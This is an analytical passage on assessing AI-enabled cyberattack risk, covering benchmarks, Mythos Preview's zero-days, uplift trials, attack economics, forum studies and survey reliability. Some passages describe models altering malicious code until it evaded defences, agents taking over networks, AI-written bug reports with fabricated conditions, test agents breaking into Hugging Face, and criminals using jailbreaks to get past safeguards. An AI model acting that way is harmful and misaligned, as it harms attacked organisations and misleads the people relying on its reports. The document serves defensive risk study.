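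Security software alone doesn't always stop the models. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which uses real flaws in web applications, some models altered their malicious code until it got past the target machine's defences. They also found weaknesses that the test's designers had not known about, which makes it less likely that models succeed only by recognising a puzzle with a planted solution.

AISI also tried models on a copy of its own research platform, a defended cloud system. Over two weeks, its staff used the models to look for configuration mistakes and found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This was a real weakness in a system that professionals had tried to secure. But the staff knew the platform and wanted the models to succeed, so the exercise is better evidence of what AI can do for a defender or a malicious insider than for an outside attacker.

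### The zero-days of April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, but it could describe only a few because most were still unpatched and the details would have helped attackers. The examples included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD that gave an outsider complete control of a server. For many of the others, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its reports so that it could later prove it had written them by that date.

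Outsiders could confirm the examples because the affected projects fixed the flaws and anyone can read the corrected code. Mozilla later announced that one release of its Firefox browser had fixed 271 flaws found with the model. Anthropic's total was harder to check because Anthropic extrapolated it from 198 of the model's reports. Human reviewers had examined those reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. This method is reasonable if the reviewed reports resembled the rest, but not if reviewers received the most convincing ones first.

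Exploiting a flaw is a separate step from finding it, and a model can score highly on a test of exploitation by using the same few flaws repeatedly. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model achieved full code execution in 72.4 percent of attempts in a test on Firefox. When the testers removed the two flaws it exploited most often, this fell to 4.4 percent, although the model still had at least partial success in 85.2 percent of attempts. The 72.4 percent therefore mostly measured how reliably the model could exploit those two flaws, not what share of Firefox flaws it could exploit. Still, an attacker needs only one working exploit, and Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably.

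The security company AISLE, which sells its own system for finding flaws with AI, argued that much cheaper models could do similar work. It showed small models the faulty code from some of Anthropic's examples, and all eight models it tried spotted the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE acknowledged that it had given the models the relevant function, whereas Mythos Preview had started with the whole program.

The difference matters because most of the work in finding a flaw is the search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them contains a serious flaw. A small model always recognises the flaw, but also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound functions. Shown only the faulty function, it gets a perfect score. Run on the whole program, it produces one real finding and about 500 false alarms, and somebody has to check them all. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program and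 the same budget, and would count false alarms as well as real findings.

AISLE still has a point against crediting the model alone. A simple script can feed a program to a small model one function at a time, and a second model can sort the results. If that works well enough, attackers don't need Mythos Preview to find such flaws, and keeping it from the public delays them less than it seems to. AISLE's experiment is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, and a small model that can recognise a flaw may not be able to write the exploit.

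### The argument over GPT-4 in 2024

An earlier dispute shows that people can reason badly about such results and still turn out to be right. In April 2024 Fang, Bindu and colleagues published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. A one-day is a flaw that is public but that some users have not yet fixed. The researchers gave a GPT-4 agent the public descriptions of 15 such flaws, and it exploited 13 (87 percent). The other models and ordinary scanning tools they tested exploited none. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited only one (7 percent).

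The security researcher Chris Rohlf replied with a post titled *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. He pointed out that the agent could search the web, where exploits for most of the flaws were available, so GPT-4 might have found and followed those. Fang and colleagues had not released their prompts, so nobody could check whether it had. Many of the flaws were also simple ones in little-known web software.

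These objections were strong, and the study was weak evidence for the claim in its title. But the title of Rohlf's rebuttal also claimed more than his argument could support. He had shown only that the experiment might not have measured the ability, not that models lacked it. Anyone who relied on the rebuttal to predict what models would do next was soon wrong. By 2026 the strongest models could write complete exploits for about half of ExploitBench's flaws in V8, a much harder target than the web software of 2024.

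Rohlf's question still applies to ExploitBench. The vulnerabilities it tests have been public for a while, and training data from 2026 may include instructions for exploiting some of them. Zero-days are better evidence in this respect, since nobody has published instructions that a model could copy.

### Bug reports that assume the break-in

A demonstration can also succeed because its author gives the attacker too much at the start. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a software developer describes AI-written reports with this fault. One warned that visitors could read a web server's list of user accounts if the server's public folder contained a link to that list, but somebody would first have to put the link there. Another claimed that an attacker could crash a program, but its demonstration called an internal function directly, bypassing the checks that normally surround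 it. The developer finds that AI does this most often when asked for flaws in software that has no obvious ones.

The proposed remedy is to ask for a demonstration of the whole attack chain under realistic conditions. If the attack needs an earlier breach, the reader should judge only what it adds to what the attacker could already do after that breach.

One of the developer's own examples suggests that the subtraction can leave a real gain for the attacker. A web application signs its cookies (small files that identify a user) with a secret key, and a report warned that anyone who obtained the key could run code on the server. The developer counts this as a fabricated condition. But in many applications a stolen key would only let an attacker pose as another user, and control of the server is much worse. Keys do leak, so this report seems closer to the exception the developer allows for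 a weakness that makes another common problem much more serious.

The post draws on one person's inbox, so it doesn't show how common such reports are, but the reports are a reason to distrust any count of AI-found flaws that no human has reviewed. Results from tests of attackers also need adjusting, because some tests leave out the initial break-in. AISI's ranges begin inside the network, and the university prototype behind PromptLock assumed an attacker who was already on the victim's machine. Neither assumption is a mistake, since both sets of researchers stated it, but people who retell the results often leave it out.

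### What a capability score leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that even a perfect test of capability would not measure risk. They divide a risk assessment into three parts: identifying what could go wrong, estimating how often it will happen and estimating how much harm it will do. A benchmark covers one hazard and provides part of the estimate of frequency, but it doesn't measure whether attackers will adopt the tool. Adoption is more likely if the tool cuts attackers' costs, lets them attack more victims at once, needs little skill or gets past existing defences. The harm depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

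Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models can write convincing emails cheaply. An industry group saw a sudden drop in phishing after Freenom, a provider of free web addresses, shut down its service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not what had been holding phishers back. They also cite Herley's suggestion that some scammers deliberately write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincing an AI's emails are would measure the wrong thing.

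Lukošiūtė and Swanda also warn that researchers can spend years on a threat that never materializes. A 2013 paper described how tiny changes to an image can make an AI system misclassify it. The paper has more than 18,000 citations, but they found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals used the method to do harm.

Their general argument holds, but they conclude too much from the phishing figures. Low adoption could explain a flat total, but so could attackers switching to AI without sending more emails. Their verdict that AI poses only a moderate risk as a cybersecurity assistant was about chatbots answering questions in early 2025, so it can't be assumed to apply to agents that run whole intrusions.

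Events in the autumn of 2026 fit the framework better than they fit the test scores. Test scores had jumped in April, but the NCSC dated the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only from September. Martin recounts that the agency attributed the rise largely to hacking frameworks built for testing defences, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency added that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. Cost and ease of use had changed. Both are on Lukošiūtė and Swanda's list of factors, and no capability benchmark measures either.

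### Trials with and without AI

In the best uplift studies, researchers randomly assign who gets access to AI, so the groups should differ only by chance and by that access. Few other designs can show what a person gains from AI.

Phishing is well suited to such experiments. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people in four groups. In the group that got generic phishing emails, 12 percent clicked on the link. The click rate was 54 percent both for personalised emails by human experts and for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. It was 56 percent when the AI had some human help.

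The AI's emails therefore did 4.5 times as well as generic emails and no better than an expert's. CSIS quotes the same figure from Microsoft, and it probably comes from this experiment. If so, the "traditional" emails in that comparison were the generic ones, and the figure leaves out the experts, who matched the AI. That tie is imprecise, because with about 25 people in each group, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly 28 percentage points in the AI's favour to 28 in the experts'. An attacker who can't afford an expert would still gain a lot from the AI, because it did the expert's work automatically.

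In *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), Wan and colleagues tested whether Meta's Llama 3 model helps people hack. They recruited 62 Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half novices. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge with only the internet, then an hour on a similar challenge with Llama 3 as well. With the model, novices completed 22 percent more stages and experts 6 percent fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

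This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. Everyone used the AI second, so practice may have helped the novices and tiredness may have hurt the experts. The comparison is also badly out of date. Llama 3 answered questions, while GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a simulated network without help. A novice who had such an agent without its safeguards and a way into the network would only need to start it. It is clear without a trial that most novices would fail on Zero Energy by themselves, so their uplift on that task could be close to the maximum, while an expert's would be smaller.

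Biology has better trials, and their results depend heavily on the task. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written questions about creating biological threats. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

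Two years later, the measured benefit of AI on written and computer tasks was much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with expert results, novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet. The models often did even better on their own than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the best performance the models could give.

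The research organisation Active Site (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to practical laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

Nine successes are too few to prove that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory. Calculated from these counts, the 95 percent interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The data are compatible with AI making success far less likely or nearly three times as likely. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference.

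The results on less demanding measures are weak evidence that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and on one of them 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent without AI. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect, but it makes a fourfold increase like the one on the computer tasks unlikely. Laboratory work requires manual skill as well as knowledge of what to do, and a chatbot can't supply that skill.

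The Active Site trial used models from mid-2025. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, but did not think it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The trial can't refute that judgement, because its models are more than a year older than Mythos 5.1 and it was too small to rule out substantial help even from them. A new trial would need roughly 320 novices in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

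## Evidence on what attacks cost and earn

An attack that works can still lose money. Most criminals want to make a living, so whether they use a new ability depends on what it costs, what it earns and what else they could do with their time. Evidence about costs and earnings can help explain why an ability that is obvious in tests may be hard to find in crime records, and can suggest which victims attackers will turn to next.

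### The break-even condition

For an attacker who wants money, an attempt is worth making if

*s* × *V* > *C* + *M* + *R*

Here *s* is the probability of success and *V* is the value obtained. *C* is the cost of the attempt and *M* is the expected cost of cashing out, such as laundering a ransom or finding a buyer for stolen data. *R* is the expected cost of arrest, meaning the chance of arrest times what the attacker would give to avoid it.

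Suppose a gang pays an operator $3,000 for each attempt to break into a company. One attempt in five succeeds and brings in $50,000, so the expected income per attempt is $10,000. If cashing out and the risk of arrest cost another $2,000, the gang's expected profit is $5,000. An AI agent costs $1,000 per attempt but succeeds 12 percent of the time, so with the same other costs the expected profit is $3,000. The gang has no reason to switch to the agent, even though it is profitable, because AI has to earn more than an existing tool to replace it.

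But the gang may be able to use both a human operator and AI agents. If it has one trustworthy operator, who can handle one company a week, it can use agents to attack all the others and make $3,000 on each attempt. So AI can add to the number of attacks even if it is worse than a person.

AI mostly lowers *C*, because an agent can research a target, write a program or spend hours working through a network. It may raise or lower *s*. It can also raise *V* a little by picking out the valuable files, as Claude did for GTG-1002. It affects *M* much less, since somebody still has to move the money through bank accounts or currency exchanges. *R* could rise or fall. A smaller gang has fewer people who might talk to the police, but an AI company may keep logs of what the gang asked for.

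Small increases in several factors can combine into a large increase in harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates yearly harm as the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes, the probability of success and the damage per success. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, total harm would be about five times as high, although no single increase would look alarming.

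### The price of a break-in

In September 2026, Marcus Hutchins estimated the cost of an AI break-in in the MalwareTech post *Machine Speed is a lie*. He used AISI's April test, in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts. At 100 million tokens, an attempt would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many tokens the model writes, which cost more than those it reads. At a 30 percent success rate, each compromise would cost about $8,300 to $41,700. Hutchins concludes that a criminal could easily hire several people for the same money.

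This is a fair point for April's model and prices. AISI estimated that the network would take a human expert 20 hours, so the AI cost as much as an expert who charges between about $415 and $2,085 an hour. The true cost was probably near the bottom of that range, because agents read far more than they write and a successful attempt may end before the token limit. However, the success rate is uncertain. Its 95 percent interval is 7 to 65 percent, so the cost per compromise could be anywhere from about $4,000 to $180,000.

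By September the calculation was out of date, because a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts in May. The table shows how the result changes with the success rate and the price. Its last column assumes that one victim in four pays the ransom and that the gang keeps 70 percent after laundering, so each dollar demanded brings in 17.5 cents on average.

| Case | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per compromise | Smallest ransom demand that covers it |
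|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchins's figures | $2,500–$12,500 | 30% | $8,300–$41,700 | $48,000–$238,000 |
| Same price, newer version | $2,500–$12,500 | 60% | $4,200–$20,800 | $24,000–$119,000 |
| Price falls tenfold | $250–$1,250 | 30% | $830–$4,170 | $4,800–$23,800 |
| Both changes | $250–$1,250 | 60% | $420–$2,080 | $2,400–$11,900 |

A company that could face a demand for $1 million was worth attacking even when the attack cost $41,700, because the expected income was $175,000. The cost of an attack matters more when the victim is small. A dental practice that could pay at most $10,000 would bring in $1,750 on average, which is a loss at April's prices but may be a profit after a tenfold fall.

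A fall of that size is plausible. In December the fastest run on Zero Energy, a harder network, cost about $50. Hutchins's price for a single attempt is 50 to 250 times as high. Other runs presumably cost more than $50.

Criminals also don't have to pay the list price. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found a lively trade in resold AI accounts on cybercrime forums. Using a stolen account isn't quite free, because the thief could have sold it and the provider may close it halfway through an attack. But if an account that would sell for $100 provides $2,500 of computing, the attempt costs the thief only the $100 from the lost sale.

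Other expenses, including the cost of the initial break-in, which AISI's test left out, don't fall with the price of computing. Suppose that buying access, renting servers and negotiating with the victim cost $5,000 per compromise. At the lower end of Hutchins's range, a tenfold fall in the price of computing would then reduce the total by 56 percent, from $13,300 to $5,800.

Hutchins also argues that criminals can buy almost anything as a service, from malware to access to a company's network, and that nearly all of it is cheaper and more effective than doing the work themselves with AI. He gives no prices, but the claim is plausible. The sellers can use AI too, however, so their customers may be paying for AI without knowing it.

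Hutchins's best argument is that a simple script could automate most of the usual route through a company network. He believes gangs haven't written one because they already succeed often enough by hand that it isn't worth the time and money. If so, they had little use for expensive AI agents in 2026. But AI coding tools reduce the time and money needed to write such a script.

### Why most people escape attacks that would work

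In their 2011 paper *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Herley and his colleague Dinei Florêncio asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year even though many have poor security. They argued that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on the average person. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the attacker could take from those accounts.

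Suppose one person in 1,000 uses their dog's name as a password, and each of these accounts yields $200. An attack on a million people would then earn $200,000. If researching each person takes ten minutes at $6 an hour, the attack costs $1 million, so nobody does it. The thousand careless people are safe because the attacker can't tell who they are without researching everyone. If an AI agent can do the research for 5 cents per person, the cost falls to $50,000 and the attack makes a profit of $150,000, even though the technique is the same and nobody's security has become worse.

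The difficulty of cashing out would still limit the damage. If the gang can empty only 100 accounts before the banks notice, it would spend $5,000 researching 100,000 people and steal $20,000. The attack would still be profitable, but it would do a tenth of the harm it would do without that limit.

Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguished attacks such as spam, which cost about the same however many people they reach, from attacks that take effort for each victim. He argued that the extra effort is profitable only against people who have far more to steal than average, and only if the attacker can tell who they are. Cheaper tailoring makes it profitable to target people of ordinary means individually. The AI system in the 2024 phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues could already do this tailoring by itself.

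Tailoring also includes the conversation after the first message. Herley's idea about deliberately implausible scam emails depends on replies taking a lot of time to answer, but a scammer with a chatbot can answer everyone. The forum members Hughes and colleagues studied reported mixed results. One wrote that chatbots in sexual chat scams are easy to spot when the victim asks a complicated question, and others thought victims were becoming warier.

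Most attacks that could happen never have, as people who dismiss AI threats sometimes point out. But if cost is the reason, as Herley argues, some of those attacks should begin once they become cheap enough.

### Which stages AI makes cheaper

Google DeepMind built a method for evaluating models around the same idea. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main risk is a collapse in the time, money or skill needed for demanding stages of an attack. They propose tracking a "basket" of typical attacks, as statisticians track a basket of groceries to measure inflation. After analysing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, they chose seven kinds of attack for the basket, including phishing and zero-days, and looked for the demanding stages in each.

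To check their choice of stages, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, without AI. The experts assumed that a Google specialist of median skill would do the work, and the researchers converted their estimates from days into dollars at $500,000 a year. On average, preparing the malware or exploit accounted for 36 percent of the estimated cost, reconnaissance for 19 percent and the attacker's final actions in the network for 18 percent. The other four stages together accounted for about 28 percent.

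These shares limit what AI can save by helping with only one or two stages. If preparing the malware became free, the average attack would cost 36 percent less. If reconnaissance also became free, the attack would cost 55 percent less. For the cost to fall tenfold, AI would have to help with nearly every stage.

The estimates may not fit an ordinary gang. The researchers picked the thirteen attacks for their exceptional impact, and states carried out several of them. SolarWinds alone raised the average cost of the final actions from $16,500 to $525,000. The estimates also omit the cost of laundering, because the attack chain stops before that step. If a gang pays its members a tenth of the assumed salary, it also saves only a tenth as much for each day of work that AI replaces.

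Rodriguez and colleagues recommend measuring how much time and effort AI saves at each expensive stage of an attack, but they report success rates, which don't measure savings. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 exercises with a limit of 30 commands per exercise. Solving an exercise saves nothing if running the model costs more than hiring an expert. A model that gets only halfway may still save a great deal if a person can finish from there.

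The researchers judged that the model they tested couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That result is weak evidence about the agents of December 2026, which can take over a whole simulated network and so cut the cost of several stages of an attack at once. The question behind the framework is still useful, but to answer it, someone would have to repeat the tests with current models and record the costs.

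### What criminals discuss on forums

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of AI adoption in a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI or related terms, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them by hand.

Novices got little out of chatbots, largely because they could already download working scripts. More skilled members saved some time on ordinary programming. AI made the most difference in businesses that were already automated and had thin margins, such as social media bots, romance scams and junk websites that earn money from ads. The break-even condition predicts this, since a chatbot offers little advantage over a free script.

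Safeguards also made AI harder for attackers to use. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. A determined attacker could find a new jailbreak, but it is hard to run a business on a method that keeps failing. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the prices of services that get around safeguards could help measure how well safeguards work.

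In a later sample, which ran to July 2026, forum members began using Claude for programming in large numbers in January. Many then complained that they couldn't make money from what they had built. Hughes and colleagues describe AI coding as a new baseline rather than a gold rush. But low profits don't mean low harm. If every spammer sends twice as many messages and competition halves the income from each one, no spammer earns more, but the public gets twice as much spam.

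Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied nine fraud boards on Dread, a dark web forum, and sorted them by stage of the crime. Of about 373,000 posts and comments between 2018 and January 2026, 1,102 mentioned AI, and 62 percent of these were on the hacking board. The board about attacking banks had three mentions and the one about laundering money had five.

The small size of those two boards doesn't explain the difference. At the rate seen on the boards about fraud techniques, they would have had about 30 mentions of AI instead of eight. The laundering board also had the most replies per post, which the researchers take as a sign that laundering is complicated. Both findings fit the idea that AI helps less with cashing out than with the work before it.

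Other conclusions in the study are weaker. Even on the hacking board, only about 1 percent of the content mentions AI, though Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the boards where people share knowledge. Part of the twentyfold rise in monthly mentions they report after the release of ChatGPT was inevitable, because their most frequent search term was "ChatGPT", which nobody could have used before the product had that name.

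Both studies measure what people write on open forums. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had brought large gains, forum members would be selling tools and guides for it. That is a good argument about petty crime, which depends on shared guides, but it is weaker for a ransomware gang that has its own programmers and good reason to keep an effective method secret. The attacker whom Sophos caught with about a dozen AI agents in May 2026 didn't need a forum to find customers. Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic, but their data end two months before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported.

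### A steady share of 100,000 flaws

If AI makes it cheaper to find and exploit software flaws, there should be evidence of this in the public register of flaws. The register grew faster in 2026 than ever before. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4 percent.

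This percentage can stay steady, and sound reassuring, while the number of exploited flaws doubles along with the total. The tracking site CVE.ICU, which Cornelißen also cites, counted 48,150 flaws in all of 2025 and 97,664 in 2026 by the morning of 14 November. At 1.4 percent, about 670 of the 2025 flaws and 1,370 of the 2026 flaws would be exploited.

Direct counts of exploited flaws don't clearly show a doubling. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as before (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Google's threat analysts counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that rate the yearly total would rise by two thirds. Google's figures are much lower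 than VulnCheck's, so the two companies must be counting different things.

The total number of flaws is an unreliable denominator too. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, doesn't divide exploited flaws by published ones because more organisations can now add entries to the register, which increases the total even if the software hasn't changed. Attackers have also had little time to exploit many of the newest flaws. For flaws that VulnCheck listed as exploited in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to listing was 80 days, so the exploited share of the autumn's flaws may still rise.

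The number of flaws known to be exploited also depends on who is watching for attacks. In November VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free program for medical records, and attackers were exploiting newly published flaws within a day. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws over 23 days. None of the eight was on the US government's list of exploited flaws in early December.

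The number of exploited flaws is also not the same as the number of attacks. The 1,000 attacks on the OpenEMR decoys came from only 12 internet addresses. If the same gangs switch from old flaws to new ones, defenders have more urgent updates to install, but the number of victims may not change.

Poireault also reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent, so these flaws appear to be about as attractive to attackers as others. The figure covers flaws found with AI, whether or not attackers used AI to exploit them. Attackers may also use AI to exploit flaws that people found, and Google's analysts suspect that this saves attackers the most effort. They attribute the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly turning published flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in new zero-days.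 A published update shows roughly where the flaw is, so exploiting it probably takes less work than finding a new one.

### Why there was no crime wave in 2025

In May 2025 Malcolm Murray, the lead author of the risk models described above, asked why AI-enabled cybercrime was so hard to find when models had become so capable. He rated six explanations:

| Explanation | His rating in May 2025 | Evidence since then |
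|---|---|---|
| Safeguards keep criminals out | Low | Jailbreaks became harder to find, but capable open-weight models have few safeguards |
| Criminals are slow to adopt AI | Low | Forum members took up AI coding in large numbers only from January 2026 |
| Criminals are waiting for a better moment | Very low | No sign of this |
| Tests are cleaner than real networks | Medium to high | AI agents broke into real companies in 2026 |
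| Existing methods are cheaper | High | Ready-made scripts remained popular, but the cost of an AI break-in fell steeply in tests |
| AI helps with only part of the attack | High | Agents can take over whole test networks, but laundering still takes people |

Murray probably gave slow adoption too little weight. He argued that people take up new technology ever faster, and that ChatGPT gained a million users in five days. Those users only had to open an account, which is much quicker than reorganising a business around a new tool, a change that can take years. Murray made this point himself under the last explanation, where he compared criminals to the factory owners who took decades to redesign their work around electricity.

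He also left out hidden AI use. Total losses could rise smoothly while AI did more of the work. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2025 of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud, with losses above $893 million. These figures cover only cases in which somebody noticed or suspected AI, and some of the frauds would have succeeded without it.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If safeguards were the main obstacle, attacks should increase when a capable model without them becomes available. If cost was the main obstacle, attacks should increase when prices fall. If it was cashing out, attempts may multiply while criminals' income hardly grows. The NCSC's account of the rise since September, which describes cheap open models and resold access, fits the explanations based on cost and safeguards better than the idea that criminals were waiting for a more capable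 model. No published figures on criminals' income in autumn 2026 are good enough to test the cashing-out prediction.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

Cost arguments apply best to criminals who want money. An intelligence service doesn't sell most of what it steals, so *V* has no market price. GTG-1002 wouldn't have given up Claude just because human hackers were cheaper, especially if its own hackers were already busy. Saving labor still matters to a state, because agents let its limited trained staff attack more targets at once.

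People who attack for a cause may not need to turn their attacks into money. Whoever spoiled the food in French supermarkets, for example, had no ransom to launder. For such attackers *M* is zero, so the stage where AI seems to help least can be left out of the calculation. If they live in a country that won't arrest them, *R* is close to zero as well.

Some attacks happen without anyone weighing the costs against the benefits, as when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. Other attackers aren't after money. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm that infected about a tenth of the internet within a day, and he wasn't trying to profit from it. Falling prices could lead to more attacks of this kind, because a curious student who would never spend $8,300 to see whether an agent can take over a company might well spend $50.

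## Surveys, expert judgement and forecasts

Many assessments ask people what they have lost, what attacks they have faced or what they expect, because nobody has a full count of cyberattacks or the money they cost. Respondents can answer some of these questions from knowledge but can only guess at others, and readers can mistake a large number of guesses for a measurement.

### A lie worth $10 billion

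Florêncio and Herley's *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) explains why survey estimates of losses are fragile. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people how much they lost to online crime and uses their answers to estimate the total for a population of 200 million. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 raises the estimate by $10 billion.

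Errors by other respondents are unlikely to cancel this one, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Even if each of the other 999 people had lost $20 and forgotten about it, those omissions would lower the estimate by only $4 billion.

Mistakes of this size have happened. In 1983 a single wrongly recorded answer in a Federal Reserve survey added $1 trillion, or 10 percent, to the estimate of American household wealth. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers from a survey of about 5,000 people on identity theft that would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate of losses, roughly tripling it. The commission's estimate of identity theft losses was $47 billion for 2004, fell to $15.6 billion for 2006 and rose to $54 billion for 2008. Unless the crime really fell by two thirds and then more than tripled, these estimates are mostly noise.

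The rarity of the crime makes the estimates even less reliable. If 2 percent of 1,000 respondents are victims, the estimate comes from 20 answers. If losses are also as unequal as American wealth, about half of the total comes from one person. If 1 percent of people are victims and another 1 percent make things up, up to half of the reported victims may be invented. A bigger survey doesn't solve this, since it also reaches more liars. Victims may also be more likely to respond. If they are five times as likely to do so as other people, the survey will overstate a rare crime about fivefold.

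Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring any survey that doesn't publish its method and the median loss as well as the mean. A mean far above the median suggests that a few large answers dominate the estimate. In a 2007 phishing survey by the research company Gartner, for example, the median loss was $200 and the mean was $857.

### Asking security chiefs about AI attacks

Security vendors also survey the people in charge of security at other companies. Egress's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2023) cites a survey in which 72 percent of cybersecurity leaders said they were worried about chatbots improving phishing attacks. The question is fair because respondents know whether they are worried, but their answers don't measure how much chatbots improve phishing.

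Most security chiefs surveyed by vendors can't know whether AI attacks have hit their companies. Jack Chapman, then head of threat intelligence at Egress, wrote that no person or tool could definitively tell whether a chatbot had written an attack. A company's investigators may find an agent's logs or malware that contacts a model, but a well-written email is not proof that AI wrote it.

Nearly everyone who answers a survey of this kind may be guessing, and in the same direction, because they have read the same news about AI attacks. That would distort the result far more than one liar, whose false "yes" among 1,000 answers moves it by only a tenth of a percentage point.

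Asking security chiefs whether their company has faced an AI attack would reveal little about how common such attacks are, even if every respondent knew the truth. Suppose a company receives 1,000 phishing emails a year and AI wrote 1 percent of all phishing emails. If each email is an independent draw, the company has a better than 99.99 percent chance of receiving at least one that AI wrote. Almost every security chief at such a company could truthfully answer "yes", just as they could if AI wrote 80 percent of the emails. A survey would be more useful if it asked how many attacks the company investigated, how many showed evidence of AI use, and what that evidence was.

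### From phishing emails to all social engineering

In October 2025 the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published its yearly threat report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025). Its summary states that by early 2025, AI-supported phishing "reportedly represented more than 80 percent of observed social engineering activity worldwide". Social engineering means tricking people into helping an attacker, whether by email, by phone or through a fake website. The agency analysed 4,875 incidents for the report, so a reader might assume that the 80 percent came from those.

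The claim came from KnowBe4, a vendor that sells security training and an email filter called Defend. The chapter on AI has a narrower version, that AI played some part in over 80 percent of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025. A footnote there leads to KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025), which puts the share at 82.6 percent, based on data from Defend.

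Later accounts used the wider version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* presented it as ENISA's claim, and CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe* stated it as fact. In *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe* (2025), the vendor KnowBe4 also quoted it, attributing the 80 percent to ENISA's researchers without mentioning that the figure began with KnowBe4.

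| Version | What the percentage is a share of | What the authors left out |
|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4, report of March 2025 | Phishing emails in its own data | How it recognised the use of AI |
| Boutemeur and colleagues, chapter on AI | "All phishing emails identified" in those months | That one company identified them (only the footnote shows this) |
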